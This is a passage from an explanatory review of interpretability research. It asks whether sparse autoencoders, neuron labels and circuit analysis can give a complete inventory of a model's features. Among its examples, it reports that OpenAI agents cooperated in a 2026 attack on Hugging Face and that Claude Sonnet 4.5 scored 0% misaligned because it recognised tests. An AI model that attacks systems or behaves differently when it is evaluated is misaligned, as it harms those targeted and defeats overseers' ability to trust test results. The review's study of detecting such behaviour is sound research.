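misprints to begin with, and ten of those remain. The estimate works only if the extra misprints are as easy to find as the others. Auditors have no such assurance. Researchers plant behaviours with narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds these also helps with behaviours that arise naturally. A trait that develops gradually over trillions of tokens might be much harder to notice than one that a short burst of training has just added. The calculation also requires a count of the natural traits found, and people can agree on what counts as one misprint more easily than on what counts as one trait.

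Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own search was easy in similar ways. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it with a fixed set of questions and could compare the model before and after a brief fine-tuning. While researching something else, they also came across a trait that nobody had planted. A version of GPT-4o for internal use, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. OpenAI had not known about this, and there is no way to estimate from the study how many other such traits went unnoticed.

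### What investigators had after a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The outside investigators also spoke to nine researchers. Their main sources included no activations or parameters, and they could not question the principal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. Their inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

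## Why current methods do not produce a complete list

Investigators could not have listed everything in the model behind the Hugging Face attack, even with its parameters. Sparse autoencoders come closest to producing such a list, but their dictionaries of features omit some of what a model represents, and retraining an autoencoder changes its dictionary. Even a perfect dictionary would not show how the features work together.

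### How features can overlap

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so a researcher cannot list a model's features by going through its neurons. Going through its attention heads does not work either, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most researchers attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, though some now argue that this explanation is mistaken.

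Suppose a model has only two numbers with which to represent three features: "deadline", "discount" and "bluff". It can give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is $\cos 120° = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only "deadline" is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.

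The readings become wrong when more than one feature is active. If "deadline" and "discount" are both active, the activation is $a_1 + a_2$ and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is active independently on a share $p$ of tokens, two or more coincide on a share $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For $p = 0.01$, that is about 0.03% of tokens. If the model instead gave two features perpendicular directions and left out the third, it would be wrong whenever the third was active, on 1% of tokens. Overlapping therefore causes about a thirtieth as many mistakes. For $p = 0.5$, both arrangements fail on half of all tokens, so overlapping has no advantage. Small trained networks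 behave much as this predicts. A network with two dimensions for five features represents only the two most important when all five are usually active, and represents more of them when they are rarely active. Most of what people write about is rare in this way, since few passages mention any particular town or tactic.

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in $d$ dimensions, but far more can be nearly so. For two random directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

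$$\Pr\big(|u \cdot v| > \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

$N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions form about $N^2/2$ pairs. As long as $N$ is below $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than one, so some set of $N$ directions has no such pair. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular and allows about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, or about 72 billion in 10,000 dimensions.

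Small overlaps between feature directions add up, but a model could work with the resulting error. If 300 other features were active at equal strength along random directions in 10,000 dimensions, they would typically shift each reading by about 0.17, compared with a true value of 1. The number of dimensions in the residual stream therefore puts no useful limit on how many features a researcher should expect to find.

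Features can sometimes be recovered despite superposition. An activation gives only $d$ equations for a much larger number of unknowns, so many combinations of features would fit it. But *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains that, according to results from a field called compressed sensing, only one combination fits if few features are active at once and their directions are different enough. This assumes the directions are already known, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from examples.

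### Features missing from the dictionary

Anthropic tested how well its largest dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet covered subjects that the model knew. Claude could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They checked only the five features most active on each name, so they may have missed a few.

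Whether a concept had its own entry depended largely on how often people mention it. Dictionaries almost always had entries for common chemical elements but not for rare ones. A dictionary had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once per $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of working entries (about 12 million in the largest dictionary). A dictionary would therefore need roughly a billion working entries to cover a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A model could easily learn such a concept, because it would appear 17,000 times in a corpus the size of Apertus 1.5's training corpus.

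The dictionary can represent a concept that has no entry of its own by combining other entries. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The dictionary may represent some of the missing boroughs this way, but someone searching the list for "Lewisham" would not find it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured what dictionaries miss by using artificial activations with known features. The activations combined 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and each autoencoder was given the right number of entries and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost exclusively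 the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of entries to be active at once, recovered 43%.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. So the choice of method can matter a great deal, and a better one might fill many gaps. But the two methods' reconstruction scores would not have revealed how few features BatchTopK had found. It scored about 0.67, as did the other two unsuccessful types, and that would normally be considered reasonably good.

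### The unexplained remainder

Korznikov and colleagues' trained dictionaries reproduced about 85% of the variance in real activations from open models. The remaining 15% could contain noise, rare features or structure that a sum of directions cannot express. The J-lens does not fill this gap because it covers only a small share of a model's activity.

Even a dictionary with a very high score could be missing features, because the score is an average over many tokens. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10 million, where it accounts for 5% of the variance. It then accounts for five billionths of the total variance. A dictionary could explain 99.999% of the variance and still omit 2,000 such features. One of them might represent a tactic that an agent uses only when a negotiation is about to collapse.

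A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction that can be more or less active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear. If a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle, a dictionary could approximate the circle with four entries for morning, afternoon, evening and night, or with 24 for the hours, and neither number would be correct. The rounded map of the night sky that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found raises the same difficulty. An inventory could list the whole circle or sphere as one item, but researchers would first have to recognise that a group of entries belonged together.

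### Dictionaries that disagree

The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco. The middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each covering something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting.

In a related problem called absorption, an entry unexpectedly fails to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. An entry for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" entry covers that word. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one entry that combines the directions for "lion" and "starts with L" can reproduce the activation, while two separate entries would both add to the penalty. A monitor that watched only an entry for "bluff" might therefore miss bluffs about deadlines if a more specific entry covered them.

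Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting values and matched each entry in one with the most suitable partner in the other. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner by two measures and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary, only 30% were shared. For a small Pythia model, with about 33,000 entries per dictionary, 42% were shared. Even among nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the others.

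Some entries that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Anyone who trained only the other dictionary would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. They also found that the overlap between dictionaries was higher with an older type of autoencoder and lower with larger dictionaries.

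*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a typical entry had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Most entries reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable ones.

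The unstable entries from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. The runs seem to find the same region but represent it with different sets of directions. As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction. This method favours features that matter on average, but the feature an auditor most wants to find, such as one for concealing a mistake, might be rare and have almost no effect on average loss.

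More training data helps only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on smaller samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but for one type of dictionary on the open model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the entries strictly matched, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. More data did not reliably reduce absorption. They also proved that two dictionaries will converge on the same entries if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of its entries, but extra data cannot make it unique.

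*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives a simple case where the list of features is not unique. If two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot separate them. For example, if every buyer in a corpus who mentioned a rival offer was bluffing, "rival offer" and "bluff" could be one entry or two.

### The case for a single correct list

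Peng and colleagues think a correct list may exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, chosen from a large set whose directions are sufficiently different. If the inputs also cover enough combinations of features, no other list of the same size can describe every activation exactly with as few active features, and a smaller list would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

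They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word saves a word, but describing a tree on its own would then take a clumsy combination such as "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better across many situations.

Their theory also predicts that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature should still find the most common ones. They prove this for any feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

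$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

where $m$ is the size of the dictionary, $M$ is the total number of features, the sum adds up the frequencies of all but the $m$ most common features, and $C$ is a constant.

The researchers tested the theory with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

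Some lost features also came back as dictionaries grew. An entry for text beginning with "a", for example, became harder to find and then easier again. This pattern disappeared when the researchers allowed more entries to be active at once in the smaller dictionaries, so excessive sparsity may cause much of the splitting. The largest dictionary for one model contained both general and specific entries, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

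These results are the best evidence against the view that larger dictionaries just keep splitting concepts into narrower ones. They are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, since common features can be stable while many rare ones are not, and the two studies used different models and matching rules. But the proof covers few rare features. Suppose a dictionary omits 1,000 features that are each active on one input in a million. Their frequencies add up to 0.1%, so the guarantee applies only to features active on at least $C$ times 0.1% of inputs. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the proof guarantees. Peng and colleagues did not test a model that generates text, where activations change with every token.

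### Explanations of untrained networks

A list can also contain entries that reveal nothing about what the model learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI models have similar problems. It reports training a probe on the activations that 300 sentences from film reviews produced in a language model with random parameters. The model had learned nothing, but the probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable.

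Correcting for multiple comparisons would have removed the salmon's supposed emotions, but it would not fully solve the problem for language models. Even a network with random weights passes on information about the words it receives, and words such as "dreadful" are good evidence of an unfavourable review, so the probe's success, though not due to chance, does not show that the network learned anything about opinions.

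Sparse autoencoders can give similarly misleading results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models and on copies with random parameters. A separate language model described each sampled entry, then used the description to judge which words activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. They worked no better than chance in a control that replaced every token with fresh random noise, so the test does not give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure that language already has.

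However, entries from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while entries in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract features. Individual entries may therefore be informative even when the average score is not.

Korznikov and colleagues found that the scores also fail to detect a bad dictionary. They fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values throughout training, for example the direction of every entry. On real activations, the best scores from these restricted versions were close to those of fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

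*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing any finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a conventional significance test, because the trained network would beat all of them by luck at most 1 time in 21. Many such checks take little compute, but they rule out only the explanation that training made no difference, so a feature could pass and still have the wrong label.

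### Connections that do nothing useful

Even if every entry in a dictionary were correct, a researcher would need to know how the features affect one another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried to read this from the parameters of a transformer with one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They calculated the strength of every direct connection, or "virtual weight", between its parts. For the simplest path, from an input token $i$ to an output token $j$, this is

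$$w_{ij} = u_j \cdot e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the list of 256 numbers that represents the input token and $u_j$ is the list that the model uses to score the output token. There are about 16.8 million such connections, but the two tables together contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training cannot set each connection separately, so adjusting a useful one also changes others.

To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection, called an interference weight, can only make predictions worse, but other paths usually outweigh it, so training has done little to remove it. In a larger model, a strong connection from "affair" to "blackmail" might look like part of a harmful circuit but have just as little effect.

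Turner and colleagues therefore measured how much each connection changed the model's output. For a sample of connections, they also tested whether removing each one raised or lowered the loss. Ranking by effect moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" in second place. The great majority of the most influential connections were helpful, meaning that removing them raised the loss. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms).

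However, the model's 2.9 million parameters had become 331 million connections, so removing 70% left about 99 million. Even an optimistic estimate, based on keeping 90% of the total benefit, put the number needed at about 8 million, almost three times the original parameter count. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would make the description shorter. For example, many separate connections between tokens might reduce to a few between parts of speech.

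Attribution graphs avoid most of these connections, but each graph covers just one prompt. Another remedy is to train models with most of their parameters fixed at zero. Turner and colleagues note that this makes circuits easier to read but the models less capable. They add that a replication found the small circuits could misrepresent what the model computes.

### More than one circuit that fits

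Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. This works poorly when a model has backups. Suppose that either of two parts, A or B, is enough to make an agent refuse a low offer. A researcher who removed one part at a time would see no change, because the other part still works, and would conclude that neither mattered. A researcher looking for the smallest sufficient circuit would find A alone or B alone, and have no reason to prefer either.

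This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence could single out one explanation even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, including circuits that were both accurate and as small as possible. Large models can also have several routes to the same answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used both a direct association between Dallas and Austin and a route that first identified the state as Texas.

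More varied interventions can reduce the ambiguity. Removing A and B together would reveal that the agent has a backup, and exchanging activations between two prompts can distinguish explanations that removal cannot. When several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Some researchers believe a network implements one true algorithm, but they still need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Others care only whether an explanation helps them predict or control a model, so they can accept several at once.

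Finding the circuits is also a hard search problem. A set of 40 parts has about a trillion subsets, any of which could be a circuit, and 300 parts have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. To find every backup pair among 12 million features by brute force, a researcher would have to test 72 trillion pairs. At a million tests a second, that would take a little over two years, and testing every group of three would take about nine million years.

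A search can be feasible even when the number of possibilities is huge. A list of 300 names has even more possible orderings, yet a computer can sort it almost instantly. Researchers also have shortcuts, such as using gradients to estimate the effect of removing each part. But estimates made one part at a time can miss A and B for the same reason that single removals do. Even without backups, the amount of computation is a problem. Turner and colleagues wanted to know what share of their tiny model's 331 million connections was useful, but they could estimate the helpfulness of only a few thousand.

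### What more computing could settle

More computing could fill many of the gaps in a dictionary. One with a billion working entries would be about 80 times as large as Anthropic's largest and would need about 80 times as much data. If the computing required grows in proportion to both, training it would take roughly 7,000 times as much, and it would cover only one layer of a medium-sized model from 2024. That would be expensive but not impossible. More computing would also allow repeated training runs, comparisons with random networks and tests of more combinations of parts.

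Making a complete list requires deciding what counts as one concept. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), an ideal dictionary has an entry for every concept, with no mixed, duplicate or dead (never active) entries. A dictionary with too few entries must omit or combine concepts, and one with too many must contain duplicate or dead entries. To know the right number, someone would have to decide whether San Francisco is one concept or eleven, and whether the time of day is one or 24.

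If Peng and colleagues are right about atomic features, the model determines the answer for San Francisco, and larger dictionaries should converge on it. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on a model that generates text, with dictionaries large enough to include rare features. But the theory covers only features, so it provides no rule for deciding whether two circuits are one item or two when each can make an agent refuse a low offer.

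## The dispute over how much of a network can be read

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata, who helped convince the field of this while studying image models, now thinks that view was mistaken. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons are readable, so researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second one to untangle it.

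If he is right, anyone compiling an inventory would have a fixed list to start from. Everyone who studies the same model has the same neurons, whereas retraining an autoencoder changes its dictionary. Rotating the neurons, unlike rotating the residual stream, would also change what the model computes, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire stands to gain if people believe models are readable. This makes checks by outsiders more valuable, though it doesn't count against the evidence.

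### The evidence from image models

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a sign of superposition, in which a network uses one neuron for unrelated things because it has too few neurons to give each its own. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

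He also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to retrieve. After looking again, Cammarata concluded that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. He knows of no other published circuit that shows a feature stored this way.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. His best evidence is a version he trained with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, in which 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a lack of room had caused the mixtures, a network of the same size should still have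 had them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for specific cars.

This undermines the best-known examples of superposition in a real network, but not those that researchers have deliberately produced in tiny networks. Language models also have to represent far more than the contents of photographs. And even if every neuron in a language model represented only one thing, the neurons' outputs would still overlap, because hundreds of thousands of neurons or more add to a residual stream of a few thousand numbers.

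### How a neuron acquires several jobs

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then branches out to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

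Under superposition, a researcher who knows one of a neuron's functions can infer almost nothing about the others. If the functions develop out of one another, they should be related, and one description may cover them all. Cammarata reports this pattern everywhere he has watched neurons develop, including in the messy later layers of the original InceptionV1 design.

People can easily find a connection between any two things they know share a neuron, so relatedness alone is weak evidence. A better test is the order in which the neuron came to respond to them during training. It should respond to "iy" first, then "diy", then "do it yourself", which anyone with saved checkpoints can check. Even with a clear history, an auditor may not be able to predict what the neuron will respond to next.

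### Ninety per cent of what?

Earlier attempts to interpret the neurons of language models mostly failed. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have a single main function, though many of these also have minor offshoots. They found two related functions in about 7% and do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

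A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many modern models calculate the activation as a product,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input from the residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are lists of numbers fixed by training. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If $g \cdot x$ is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 when $u \cdot x$ is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed direction $w$ to the residual stream. Its two poles therefore push the model's predictions in opposite directions, and different kinds of text may trigger them.

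The published configuration of Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons in each, which makes

$$64 \times 25{,}600 \times 2 = 3{,}276{,}800 \text{ poles}$$

At Cammarata's rates, about 2.9 million of these poles have one main job, 230,000 have two, and between 66,000 and 131,000 remain unexplained. The rates do not show whether the unexplained poles matter, and a few thousand of them could easily hold something an auditor would want to know.

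Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the numbers, and says he kept them because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without any. The result depends on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he considers only strong activations, in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron seem more mixed than it is. One tool assigned the *Titanic* neuron unrelated functions because it analyzed only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often predicts the word "boat".

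Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found independent support for part of this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it simply adds the name "John" to the output, both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Gospel writer. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

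Cammarata's 90% is, for now, his team's own estimate. The 1% figure does not test it, because a neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without ever adding both at once.

### What the labels predict

A label is useful if it lets someone predict what the neuron will do on new text. Goodfire tested this in a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

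In a more demanding test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Switching off the neuron worsened the language model's predictions, and substituting the estimated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in the test. The researchers also used descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons, since a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

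The 95% may overstate how accurate the descriptions are, however, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. The 73% applies only where activations are strong. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and describe a Colorado neuron with a second mode for "Tornado". Because that mode is rare, an auditor who read only "Colorado" would be right about the neuron nearly every time.

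The researchers concentrate on strong activations because the model works almost as well without the others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. But this loss is an average, so, like an autoencoder's reconstruction score, it could hide damage to a rarely used tactic.

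A pseudonymous group tried the same thing on 23 open models. As inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports, larger models can lose a greater share of their neurons for the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share they must keep on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it must keep is much higher. The other families of ordinary, or "dense", models follow the same pattern:

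| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

That comes to 143 million activations for a 500-token message from a haggling agent built on the largest Gemma 3 model. Each might have a good label, but nobody could read them all.

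inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire tested looks less sparse when one includes the expert that it uses on every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better way of ranking them reduces this to 12%. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not repeated that check on the model Goodfire used, where the router depends much less on what the token is. It still credits research of November 2025 from Transluce, an AI research organisation, with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. The case for neurons as units therefore does not rest on Goodfire's work alone.

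Auditors most need to predict unusual behaviour, which may come from unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. The post also suggests that an explanation should tell someone more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt, a standard that detecting Colorado in a passage about Colorado would not meet.

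Some evidence does connect neurons with what a whole model does. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output directions steered models about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also helped show why most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, seemed only to hide it.

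### From labels to an inventory

If Goodfire had an accurate label for every neuron in Qwen3-32B, the list would still leave out the attention layers, which have no neurons of this kind. A model depends on those layers when it looks back through a story to find what a character believes.

The list would also describe neurons one at a time, but Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so someone could still read the fact, but only by reading them as a group. As with any list of features, no one could tell from the labels "deadline" and "bluff" whether an agent bluffs when a deadline is near.

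This helps explain how Cammarata can say that most neurons are readable while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Both could be right, because Cammarata is counting parts that have a recognisable job and Hilton is judging how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton also objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

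Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. In October, before Goodfire published its measurements, he said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Given those measurements, "hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claims about single neurons, but it still seems fair for the hope that a readable set of neurons will lead to a readable network. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but saw no significant change to the big picture.

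Cammarata has conceded some of this. He says that some people have taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In the essay itself, he writes that little in interpretability depends on exactly where one draws the line around "one thing". Nobody can call an inventory complete without such a line, though someone investigating a single circuit may not need one.

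### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Nanda's team had stopped aiming for a complete account of a network long before the essay appeared. It announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). It measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that should indicate whether a method will help with future ones.

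One reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing what accuracy would be enough. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

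The team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour because it recognised the tests. Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Anthropic could therefore discover that the 0% was misleading without a full account of the model.

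The post lists several obstacles to full reverse-engineering, including superposition and the approximation error of autoencoders. Networks also compensate when researchers switch parts off, which makes the results hard to interpret, and models increasingly work through long exchanges with tools and people. If Cammarata is right, the first two obstacles shrink, because researchers would not need to untangle neurons or approximate them. The other two would remain, because a perfectly labelled neuron can still have a backup and an agent's plan may develop over hundreds of messages.

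With its decision, the Google DeepMind team concedes that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach and that progress towards it has been disappointing. The team still calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda seems to have gone further elsewhere. The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote, in his introduction to an interview with Nanda, that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

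The choice also depends on timing, because the team says it wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five. Someone with more time, or more faith in research whose uses are hard to foresee, could accept all the team's evidence and still try to decompose a whole network. The team would want to judge that work by what it lets people do rather than by reconstruction error. By that standard, Shone and Dunlap's results on detection, steering and auditing are more relevant than the share of neurons with a single function.

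### Anthropic's change of focus

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that this aim had changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studies of how models think at other levels of abstraction.

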